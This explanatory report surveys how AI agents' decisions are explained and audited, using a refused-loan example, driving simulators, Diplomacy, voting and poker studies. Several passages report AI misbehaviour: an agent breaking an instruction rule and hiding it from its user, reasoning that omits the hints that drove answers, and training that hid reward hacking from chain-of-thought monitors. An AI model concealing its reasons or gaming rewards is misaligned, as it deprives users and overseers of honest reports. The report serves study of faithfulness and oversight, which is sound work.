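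The researchers tested AXIS on 10 driving scenarios with up to five vehicles each. Two scenarios included a driver who behaved irrationally, and three included vehicles hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations with and without access to the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation matched an expert's. It also used the explanations to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, choosing each from four options.

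| Model | Correctness without → with AXIS | Goals predicted | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction for four, but action prediction fell for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so explanations written without the simulator helped it little. Many of the differences could be due to chance, because each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points.

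The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the AXIS explanation from the round that the judge had scored highest for correctness and general quality, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. Someone using AXIS on the road would have no judge to pick the best explanation.

Another language model rated the explanations, and no people did. It often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, details a passenger might not want. The researchers plan a study with people. So far, the results show only that simulation helped language models write explanations that another language model rated higher on some measures.

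### How a team reached its result

Someone supervising a team of robots may first need to know which robots worked together and in what order. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) generate summaries that show this for agents that have learned a joint policy. In their example, a drone and two ground vehicles must rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue requires the drone and a ground vehicle, and clearing the obstacle requires both ground vehicles.

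The method takes many runs of the team, groups similar situations and finds the most probable path from start to finish. It then reduces the path to a chart with one row per robot and one column per step. In this case, the drone and a ground vehicle rescue the victim, the two ground vehicles clear the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire. The method can also answer questions about when agents do something, what they do under certain conditions, and why they don't do something else. It worked with teams of up to 19 agents.

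In slides for a 2023 talk, *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus reports two studies on explaining robots' decisions. In the first, 116 people answered two questions about the robots. Those who saw a chart got 1.8 right on average, compared with 0.9 for those who saw an animation. In the second, 88 people saw the robots' original plan and an alternative, and used an explanation to predict whether the robots could carry out the alternative. An explanation might be that the alternative would fail because robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. Participants got 3.1 out of 4 questions right with these explanations and 0.6 with those from an earlier method.

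The chart shows only the most probable sequence, so it won't explain a run that went wrong in an unusual way. It also doesn't show how much each robot contributed. If the team earns a shared reward, Shapley values can divide it among the robots, as they divide a credit score among the facts about an applicant.

Dividing a collective payoff among agents stops working as an explanation when the agents also compete. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2025) points out that such agents usually have no collective payoff to divide, and that they may cooperate one moment and turn on each other the next. In the board game *Diplomacy*, for example, if Austria takes Venice from Italy, Austria gains a city and Italy loses one. The total number of cities stays the same, so dividing it among the players would not show who gained or lost.

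### Explaining moves among partners and rivals

In *Diplomacy*, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and all of them move at the same time. Orner and colleagues used a version in which players can't talk. Moves are then the only way to communicate, so helping a neighbour also signals a willingness to cooperate later. They explain an agent's move in three ways:

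- **Expected utility for every player.** The system simulates the next turn many times with the agent's move fixed and the other players following their usual policies. For each player j it calculates the average of Rⱼ + γVⱼ(s′), where Rⱼ is the player's immediate reward, Vⱼ(s′) is an estimate of its prospects in the new position, and γ again discounts later rewards.
- **Probable moves.** The system shows what each of the other players did most often in those simulations.
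- **Correlation of interests.** The system simulates the game again without fixing anyone's move and calculates how strongly each pair of players' results are correlated. A value near 1 means that the two tend to do well together, and a value near −1 means that one tends to do well when the other does badly.

In the main example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The correlation shows that Austria and Italy have opposing interests in this position. The expected utilities show that the move is hostile to Italy and friendly to Turkey. Arrows on the map show what the other players will probably do. A person who saw only Austria's expected gain would not learn that the move might win Austria an ally.

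The team checked the correlations against the opinions of two human players, who picked out each power's main friends and enemies in 30 positions. The correlations scored 0.74 for the expert player's enemies, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.55. They did less well for the expert's friends, scoring 0.66 against 0.58 for a random order.

In the first user study, 23 of the 26 *Diplomacy* players recruited passed checks on their knowledge and consistency. Each player saw three positions, all with a stronger and a weaker strategy, and answered questions before and after an explanation. Depending on the type of explanation, players became more willing to play the stronger strategy in 57% to 65% of cases and less willing to play the weaker one in 43% to 57%. When they saw all three types together, they rated their understanding of how a strategy would affect friends and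 enemies more highly in 41% of cases. When they saw only probable moves, they did so in 23% of cases, which was not a significant improvement.

The second study used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which three agents built on GPT-4 are suspected of a robbery. The agents send one another private messages, and then each declares whether the other two are guilty. The participants were 38 computer science graduate students, but the researchers excluded 5 who said they didn't understand the explanations. In 73% of cases, the explanations moved the remaining participants towards sending the message with the higher expected utility. In 59%, they shifted participants' views of which agent was friendlier in the direction the explanation suggested. In 30%, participants felt they understood the influence of the messages better.

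These studies show that the explanations are persuasive. They are weaker evidence that people understood the games better, because the "stronger" option was whichever one the system's own estimates favoured, and participants rated their own understanding. The second set of results also looks better than it would for the public, because it excludes people who found the explanations confusing.

### Why the taxi drops Alice off first

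In a game, everyone at least knows what the players want. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, are concerned with systems that balance preferences the user can't see. In one of their examples, an app offers Bob a shared taxi that will take 30 minutes, cost him $25 and drop Alice off before him. Bob is annoyed. The app could tell him any of the following:

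- sharing the taxi saves him $10;
- Alice's destination is on his way and adds only 5 minutes to his trip;
- dropping him off first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip;
- Alice is paying $30;
- Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would be late.

The $10 saving concerns only Bob, but it explains why he should share the ride, not why Alice gets out first. Comparing the 5 minutes with the 15 explains the drop-off order and reveals little that Bob wouldn't notice during the ride. Alice's teaching schedule may be the most sympathetic reason, but she might not want a stranger to know it.

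Kraus and colleagues call this research area explainable decisions in multi-agent environments (xMASE). They distinguish it from ordinary XAI, where people generally agree on what the system should maximise, such as accuracy. Bob and Alice might disagree about what the taxi app should maximise, so Bob could understand its calculation perfectly and still think it unfair.

Sometimes a system can't give a reason without revealing someone's private circumstances. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob share a classroom and each has to teach for four hours. Alice can teach between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., and Bob between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. They can't teach at the same time, so they need every hour from 8 to 4. Only Bob can teach from 3 to 4, though he would rather not. Bob can't get a full explanation without learning that Alice is unavailable then. In a school with fifty teachers, "nobody else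 could teach at 3" would reveal much less.

Kraus and colleagues propose generating several true explanations and using machine learning to predict which one will most increase a particular user's satisfaction. This could become another form of explanation hacking, which leaves people content with decisions they ought to challenge. They mention truthfulness and the ethics of concealing information as open problems, but still make satisfaction the goal.

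Some evidence suggests that satisfaction depends on what an explanation contains. Kraus describes a study in which 208 people considered solutions to problems such as seating wedding guests, allocating tasks and planning vehicle routes. If someone asks why two guests aren't sitting together, the system solves the problem again with them seated together and compares the results. A short explanation was that total friendship at the tables would fall. A detailed one also included how much it would fall and how each guest would be affected. Both increased satisfaction and made people less inclined to complain. An apology that attributed the solution to the algorithm had no effect. The detailed explanation was significantly better than the short one only for task allocation and vehicle routes.

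In a smaller study with 57 people, explanations also made participants more likely to accept an automated mediator's proposal on where to put a bus stop or how to divide an inheritance.

### Justifying a choice from agreed principles

If the people affected by a decision can agree on some principles of fairness, a system can justify the decision without discussing anyone's personal circumstances. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, show how this might work in an election with three voters and three options:

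| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | C |
| Second choice | B | B | B |
| Third choice | C | C | A |

The winner depends on the voting rule. The Borda rule gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, so A wins with 4 points against 3 for B and 2 for C. B would win under a rule that elects the option ranked last by the fewest voters. Telling voters that A won under the Borda rule would only lead them to ask why anyone should use that rule.

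The system argues for A in small steps instead. If only voter 1 voted, A should obviously win. Voters 2 and 3 have exactly opposite rankings, so if only they voted, all three options should tie. When all three vote, voter 1 should break the tie, so A wins. A person who accepts each step has to accept the result, even if they have never heard of the Borda rule.

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extend this to any set of formal principles, which social choice theorists call axioms. Their justifications have two parts. The normative basis is the set of axioms, and the explanation is a minimal set of specific applications of them that together force the outcome. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms. Since that rule gives a single result for any set of votes, the same basis can't justify two different results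 for the same votes.

To find a justification, the algorithm assumes that A did not win and looks for a minimal set of applications that contradicts this assumption. The search is large because the argument can refer to imaginary elections, such as the one with voter 1 alone. Even with three voters and three options, there are 342 possible elections. The first version of the program took between 5 and 30 minutes to find every minimal justification for a result. In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) present a faster method that they consider efficient enough for real decisions.

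Boixel and Endriss also tested how much the axioms can justify. When all three people vote, there are 216 possible sets of rankings. In 204 of them, one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The program could justify that option's victory in 168 cases using other axioms, without assuming that such an option ought to win. It found no justification for any other sole winner. In the remaining 12 cases, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse, and the program could justify only a three-way tie.

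Arguments from axioms justify a result without explaining how the mechanism reached it. Different axioms can justify different winners from the same votes, so an organiser could pick whichever axioms support the result they prefer. People therefore need to agree on the axioms before they see the votes.

People may not agree even on majority rule. According to *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), several participants in an experiment refused to accept that majority support was enough for a proposal to pass. Their willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent.

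Other methods show each person what their own vote achieved. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a system for sharing out public money in which voters, and groups representing particular fields, spend virtual budgets on projects. Each funded project has a receipt showing how much of its support came from individuals and how much from the groups. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) similarly uses imaginary prices to check whether a committee represents voters fairly. This check can justify a fair result that looks unfair, or reveal that a result is unfair. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) reports that researchers have extended the axiom method to matching problems, where it can justify one participant's part of the outcome on its own.

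### Simulators and their limits

The voting methods need only people's rankings and some axioms. CEMA, AXIS and the methods for *Diplomacy* all need a simulator that can show what other agents would have done, and the right simulator depends on the question. Suppose a self-driving car pulls out because it wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the two collide. The simulator should reproduce the car's mistaken prediction if the question is why the car pulled out, but it has to reproduce how cyclists really behave if the question is why they collided. CEMA uses the car's own predictions, so it suits a passenger's question about the car's decision better than an investigator's question about the crash.

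A simulator also limits which causes can appear in an explanation. CEMA describes vehicles by features such as acceleration, relative speed and type of manoeuvre, which its designers chose by hand. If the car had slowed because the road was wet, ranking these features could not reveal that. The robot summaries have the same limitation, because a person must specify which facts about the task matter.

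Agents built on language models are particularly hard to simulate because they can respond differently each time. In the robbery game, Orner and colleagues tried to find each agent's most probable message by setting the model to choose the most likely next word at every step. This sometimes led to outcomes that were improbable under normal settings, so they left probable moves out of the second user study.

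The refused loan presents a more practical obstacle, because the bank may not be able to rerun every agent involved. If one company's agent reads the payslips, another's estimates the risk and the bank's makes the decision, the bank has to rerun all three to find out whether a different salary would have changed the outcome. It needs the other companies' permission to rerun theirs. Without that, it can find out how its own agent would have responded to a different risk score, but not whether correcting the salary would have changed the score.

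## Whether language-model agents report their real reasons

An agent built on a language model can supply a reason for anything it does. A bank's lending agent that refuses an application can write a clear, polite letter about debt and income even if something else led to the refusal. The letter is plausible if it sounds convincing, and faithful if it states what drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned researchers in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* not to confuse the two. Readers can judge how plausible a letter is, but they can't tell from the letter alone whether it is faithful. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give confident, coherent reasons for their choices that have little to do with the actual causes.

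A language-model agent produces two texts that could serve as an explanation: the chain of thought it writes before acting and what it tells the user afterwards. The two can conflict. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected result from one of its tools. Its chain of thought noted that a rule in its instructions applied and that it could comply by refusing. The agent broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user, though its chain of thought discussed the concealment. This is only one case, but in it the answer was less faithful than the chain of thought.

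### Changing one fact and reading the explanation

The basic test of faithfulness doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. Suppose testers give a lending agent 200 applications and record its decisions. They then add one fact to every file, a note from the branch manager recommending refusal, and run the agent again. Some approvals become refusals. For each of those, the testers check whether the agent's explanation mentions the note. The measure is a ratio:

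faithfulness = (changed decisions whose explanation mentions the added fact) / (all changed decisions)

If 50 decisions change and 10 of their explanations mention the note, the score is 20%. Applications whose decisions stayed the same don't count, because the note may have had no effect on them.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions would have changed even without the note. The testers can estimate how many by running the original files a second time. If 5 approvals turn into refusals in that second run, the note probably accounts for about 45 of the 50 changes, and the corrected score is 10/45, or 22%.

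The score covers only the fact that testers added, so an agent might mention the manager's note every time but never mention that it also marks people down for their postcode. An agent may score low because the model has no access to what influenced it, or because its training discouraged it from mentioning such things, and the score doesn't show which.

Testers can also start from the reason the agent gave. In *Are self-explanations from large language models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked models to classify a text and then edit it so that the classification would change. They gave the edited text to the same model in a fresh session. If the classification stayed the same, the model's account of what mattered was wrong. How often this happened depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, so no type was reliably faithful. A bank could use the same check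 before posting a letter. If the agent writes that €4,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, the bank can rerun the application with that change.

A third kind of test alters the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the models finish. If the answer never changes, the model didn't need the text to reach it. On some tasks the answers depended heavily on the reasoning, and on others they hardly changed. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Even then, the text can omit something that influenced the model as it wrote.

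### What the tests found up to 2025

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the basic test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Each model saw a few worked multiple-choice examples before the real question. In one version, the researchers reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the real question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They explained their answers as if they had chosen (A) on its merits. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, only one mentioned it.

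Another experiment used short stories about two people that didn't contain enough information to show which of them had done something wrong. The researchers added a weak clue about each person, then swapped the clues. A model that relied on the clues should have switched to the other person. Sometimes a model chose the same person both times, in line with a social stereotype, and cited whichever clue supported that choice. Each explanation was plausible by itself, and only comparing the two revealed the problem. Refused applicants normally can't make that comparison, because they see only one explanation.

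Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers later trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and it seemed possible that their chains of thought would be more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both rates were higher than those of comparable models without reasoning training, but they fell on harder questions. Unfaithful chains of thought were on average longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

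The researchers also trained a model on questions with planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six training set-ups, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

All these models are now obsolete, and the experiments tested them on exam questions and short puzzles, not as agents with tools. The experiments established that a chain of thought can leave out the factor that decided the answer, but they can't show how often this happens with current agents.

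### Google's accidental penalty

Newer evidence concerns how training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Developers train reasoning models with rewards, and a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of the episode, which the company cites as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

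Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common, according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

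If the features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

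Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon's behaviour. But they do suggest a danger in training agents to give explanations that people like. A bank that rewarded its lending agent for letters that drew few complaints could teach it to leave out the reasons applicants object to, without changing how it decides.

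Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was very good at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked to. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability didn't exist yet. The ability weakens the assumption that a chain of thought is a by-product the model can't shape, though it doesn't show that a model shapes it unprompted.

### What the explanations are still good for

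The tests with hints are deliberately unfavourable. They use influences that a model has little reason to mention, and every omission counts as a failure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In the lending example, an observer who reads that the agent refused an applicant because their debts exceeded 40% of their income should expect it to refuse another applicant whose debts are 45% of their income.

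The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, on 7,000 altered cases concerning health, business and ethics. Other language models tried to predict each model's decisions with and without its explanations. They measured the improvement as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains in the study ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's explanations of its own decisions also helped more than other models' explanations of those decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides that isn't available to an outsider. But between 5% and 15% of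 the explanations were badly misleading.

These results are compatible with the low scores on hints. A lending agent's letter could accurately state its usual debt limit, and so help people predict most of its decisions, but omit the branch manager's note that changed the outcome of this one. The letter would be more useful to someone who wants to know how the agent generally treats debt than to someone who suspects unfair treatment.

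OpenAI researchers have studied the chain of thought as a safety tool, which another program reads to detect misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a reader can learn from it. Some of their tests, much like the test with hints, change a fact and check whether the reader can tell that it affected the model. Readers given the reasoning did better than those given only the model's actions, and most of the models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Guan and colleagues warned that this might not hold for different training methods or larger models. Detecting misbehaviour also takes less information than giving an applicant the main reasons for the refusal, because one incriminating sentence is enough to start an investigation.

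Anthropic uses chains of thought as one piece of evidence among several. When its researchers investigate why a model did something harmful, they also look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and whether its behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the situation. Each case takes expert work, so a bank could do this for a disputed refusal, but it would be impractical for every letter the bank sends.

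### What a record of a run has to contain

Even perfectly faithful explanations can fail when several agents share the work. In the loan that passes through three companies, the payslip is misread, so the credit agency's agent calculates a poor risk score from a monthly income of €250 instead of €3,000. The bank's agent then refuses the loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low. That is its real reason, and changing the income in a test would confirm it. But examining the bank's agent could not reveal the mistake, because it happened two hand-offs earlier.

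Tracing it requires a record of the whole run. A usable one contains at least the following, shown here for the refused loan:

| Part of the record | What it can settle | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the payslip said | The payslip company and perhaps the bank |
| Messages between agents | Whether the salary was already wrong when it reached the bank | The sender and the receiver |
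| Tool calls and their results | Whether the credit agency's agent looked up the right person | The credit agency |
| Versions and settings, including the model, its instructions and any score thresholds | Whether a rerun uses the system that made the decision | Each company and the supplier of its model |
| Approvals | Whether a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and what they had seen | The bank |

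The chain of thought also belongs in the record, as a statement by the agent that investigators can compare with the rest. If it refers to two payslips but the tool calls show that the agent opened only one, investigators can see that something is wrong without understanding how the model works internally.

A record shows the order of events but not which of them caused the decision. The credit agency's agent, for example, may have received a wrong salary and ignored it. To find out whether the salary affected the decision, someone has to correct it in the logged message and rerun the later steps, as AXIS does with vehicles in a traffic simulator. This is possible only if the record includes the versions and settings, and it takes several runs to separate the effect of the correction from ordinary variation.

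### Finding the agent and the step

Long records are hard to search by hand, so researchers have tried using language models to find the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

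A decisive error is itself defined by a counterfactual. It is the earliest step in a failed run at which a correct action by the agent would have made the run succeed. In the loan example, correcting either the payslip agent's reading or the message it sent next would have led to an approval. The reading is the decisive error because it came first.

The study compared three ways to use a language model as the investigator. The model could read the whole record at once, go through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining record contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, and going step by step was best for finding the step where the error occurred. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

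Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer what may have caused a suspicious step, propose a corrected action, and predict how the run would have continued. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from about 17% to 47% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, and from 12% to 29% on the hand-built ones, whose records are more complex. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead used a small model trained to find faults. Its developers inserted faults into successful runs, so they knew exactly which agent and step were at fault, and trained the model on those runs. It beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18% on Who&When.

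Newer models may do better still, but two limitations would remain. First, some failures have no decisive error under this definition. If the payslip agent misreads the salary and the credit agency's agent separately looks up the wrong person, correcting either mistake alone may still lead to a refusal, so neither counts. Second, the benchmark contains only runs known to have failed, because its tasks have correct answers, whereas nobody tells the bank which refusals were failures. Most refusals look like the system working normally, and a tool that searched every one for a decisive error would wrongly flag many agents.

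### Checking agents' reasons at a poker table

Games partly avoid this problem, because a program can calculate how good a position is. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play. Each player has two private cards and bets on having the best hand. Players bet before any shared cards are revealed, and again after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river).

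Before every action, the agent had to write a short rationale and fill in a structured statement of what it was about to do and why. The researchers logged both with the agent's view of the game, its legal moves, its recorded beliefs about the other players, and figures that its reasons should fit. One figure was the chance of winning, which a program estimated by repeatedly dealing the unknown cards at random. The program didn't use the opponents' real cards, so the check concerns what was reasonable given the available information, not who held the better hand.

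For example, if the pot contains 90 chips and staying in costs 30, an agent should stay in only if its chance of winning is above 30/120, or 25%. An agent with a 15% chance might still pay and write that the odds favour staying in. The agents received the estimated chance as input, so that claim would contradict information the agent had.

Two kinds of auditor sorted the explanations into faithful, uncertain and rationalised. One was a language model that read the full record, a role that the playing models took in turn. The other was a set of fixed rules. Both found more rationalised explanations once the shared cards were on the table:

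| Stage | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' reasoning becomes less faithful as decisions get more complex, which fits the lower scores on hard exam questions in 2025. But the audit checks whether the stated reasons agree with the action and the odds, which isn't quite faithfulness as defined here. An agent that sincerely misjudged the odds and acted on that misjudgement would look rationalised, even though it had reported its real reason. The audit would also count an agent as faithful if it acted on a habit from its training and then cited the correct odds. The figures may therefore partly reflect agents playing worse when the game gets harder.

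The rules labelled all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, against 11% of the others, which suggests that the labels depended on the risk as much as on the explanation. The language-model auditors rated 77% of the high-risk actions and 38% of the rest as rationalised, and they too became less reliable after the flop. Most of the models in the study were small or inexpensive ones from 2025, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

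The experiment on beliefs is better evidence about causes. After each hand, an agent updated a profile of every opponent with scores between 0 and 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and tolerance of risk. The researchers then changed one score, left the rest of the situation alone and asked the agent to decide again. They shifted the score p to

p′ = σ(logit(p) ± 2.5)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ is the function that reverses it. A middling score of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. The agents changed their action in about a quarter of cases, and close to nine in ten of the changes went in the direction one would expect. Repeated runs with the original scores showed that chance variation couldn't account for the pattern.

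The profiles influenced play because the researchers fed them back to the agent before each decision, so an explanation that cites them can be faithful. A lending agent could work the same way if its developers made it write down "salary: €3,000 a year" as a separate entry and base its decision on that entry. The applicant could then see the belief and correct it. The method wouldn't reveal beliefs that the agent never wrote down.

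The beliefs were not necessarily true. The agents quickly agreed on which of the fixed-style programs were aggressive, which they could see from the betting, but disagreed about which ones tolerated risk, apparently because different models understood "risk" differently. Two agents that give the same word as a reason may therefore mean different things by it, which could matter when one agent reports "high risk" and another acts on it. The auditors judged whether a belief was too high or too low with 94.8% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the model, but were much less consistent about how far off it was.

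### Does disagreement between models explain a decision?

Some developers prefer not to rely on any one model's account of itself. In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) propose giving the same task to several different models, which answer independently. A separate reasoning model then compares the answers, removes unsafe or unsupported claims and makes the final decision, and the system keeps all the answers. Bandara and colleagues argue that this comparison makes the system explainable because it exposes uncertainty and alternative interpretations that a single model's answer would not show.

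Suppose three models assess a loan application, two recommend refusal and one recommends approval, and the reasoning model refuses it. The bank might send such split cases to a loan officer, and the applicant can learn from the split that the case was close. But the split doesn't show which fact made the difference, or why the reasoning model sided with the majority.

An example from Bandara and colleagues illustrates the second gap. Three models drafted podcast scripts from the same news articles about an immigration operation in Charlotte, and a reasoning model merged the drafts. Bandara and colleagues write that it kept only information the drafts consistently supported. But the merged script mentions videos of arrests on social media, which appear in only one draft, and leaves out advocates' concerns about racial profiling, which also appear in only one. The reasoning model's instructions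 allowed it to use a fact from a single draft if it suited the topic and didn't conflict with the others, and both facts seem to qualify. Someone with all three drafts and the instructions could see that the model included one fact and omitted the other, but not why.

The final decision therefore needs the same test as any other. The bank could switch one model's recommendation from refusal to approval and run the reasoning model again. If the outcome changes, the recommendation mattered. If the reasoning model refuses the loan even when all three recommend approval, the vote that the bank shows the applicant did not affect the result. A simple program that counted votes would avoid this uncertainty because the count would fully and accurately explain the last step, though each model's vote would still need an explanation.

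Agreement between models can mislead as well. The models all receive the same input, so if it includes a misread salary, they may all refuse an applicant who should have got the loan. Models trained on similar text may also share biases.

Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, make a more modest claim about what a structure around the model can explain. In one of their designs, language-model agents list the options and criteria for a decision, weight the criteria and score each option, and ordinary code adds up the results. For a loan, ability to repay might have a weight of 0.7 and credit history 0.3. If refusal scores 9 and 4, its total is 7.5, and if approval scores 2 and 8, its total is 3.8. Anyone can check the sum and see that ability to repay decided the outcome. Jansen and Pehlke place what they call an explainability barrier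 between this calculation and the language model that supplied the scores. A reader can't see why approval scored 2 for ability to repay, or detect the misread payslip, unless the record also keeps the evidence for each score.

In a companion paper, *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025), Pehlke and Jansen ran a similar process 100 times on a logistics problem that human analysts had already studied. On average, the system found 55.5% of the analysts' 26 factors. Where the factors matched, it agreed with the analysts 57% of the time about each one's role, such as whether it drove the others or mostly reacted to them. The analysts' list isn't necessarily right, but a transparent table can look authoritative even when other experts would dispute its choice of factors.

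### The firm that must explain and the firm that has the evidence

For the refused loan, EU law generally puts the duty to explain on the bank. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that the organisation with this duty often lacks the evidence it needs. An automated decision may pass through a model, a software service, a cloud provider and several data sources, all controlled by different companies. Each company holds part of the record and has its own reasons to keep it private.

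Incomplete logs and changes to models widen the gap. Companies that connect an outside AI service to their own systems often log what they sent and what came back but, according to Jankov and Piernot, often don't log the model version, the full prompt, the documents the service retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing of the output. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system may behave differently months after a bank tested it. If a customer disputes a refusal from April and the bank reruns the application in October, a different result could mean that the original decision was a fluke, or only that the supplier has changed the model.

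This also limits tests of faithfulness. An outside auditor who wants to repeat a decision with one fact changed needs the same model and settings, and the bank may be unable to provide either. Buying an explanation from the supplier wouldn't help, because the bank couldn't check it.

The bank can do more about the messages it exchanges with other organizations. If it stores exactly what the payslip company sent, it can show that the salary was already listed as €3,000 a year when the message arrived, and the applicant can point out the error. The bank needs the payslip itself to learn whether the agent misread it or the employer printed it wrongly, and it may never have received the payslip.

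## How explanations affect trust and reliance

Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an AI's decision, but in many experiments they have this effect even when the decision is wrong. They are more useful when people can check them. For example, a loan officer deciding whether to uphold a refusal by a lending agent could compare the agent's reasons with the applicant's payslip.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

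Much of the research on this subject builds on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automation. The review treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice or leaving it to run. Trustworthiness is whether the agent deserves trust. People can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. They can also rely on one they don't trust, as a loan officer might with 200 files to finish by Friday.

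Lee and See define misuse as relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse as rejecting automation that could have helped. Appropriate reliance avoids both. According to *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), trust can rest on an agent's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). When an agent refuses a loan application, the reasons it gives mostly concern process. A loan officer may need performance information, such as how often the agent misreads payslips, more than the reasons for the refusal.

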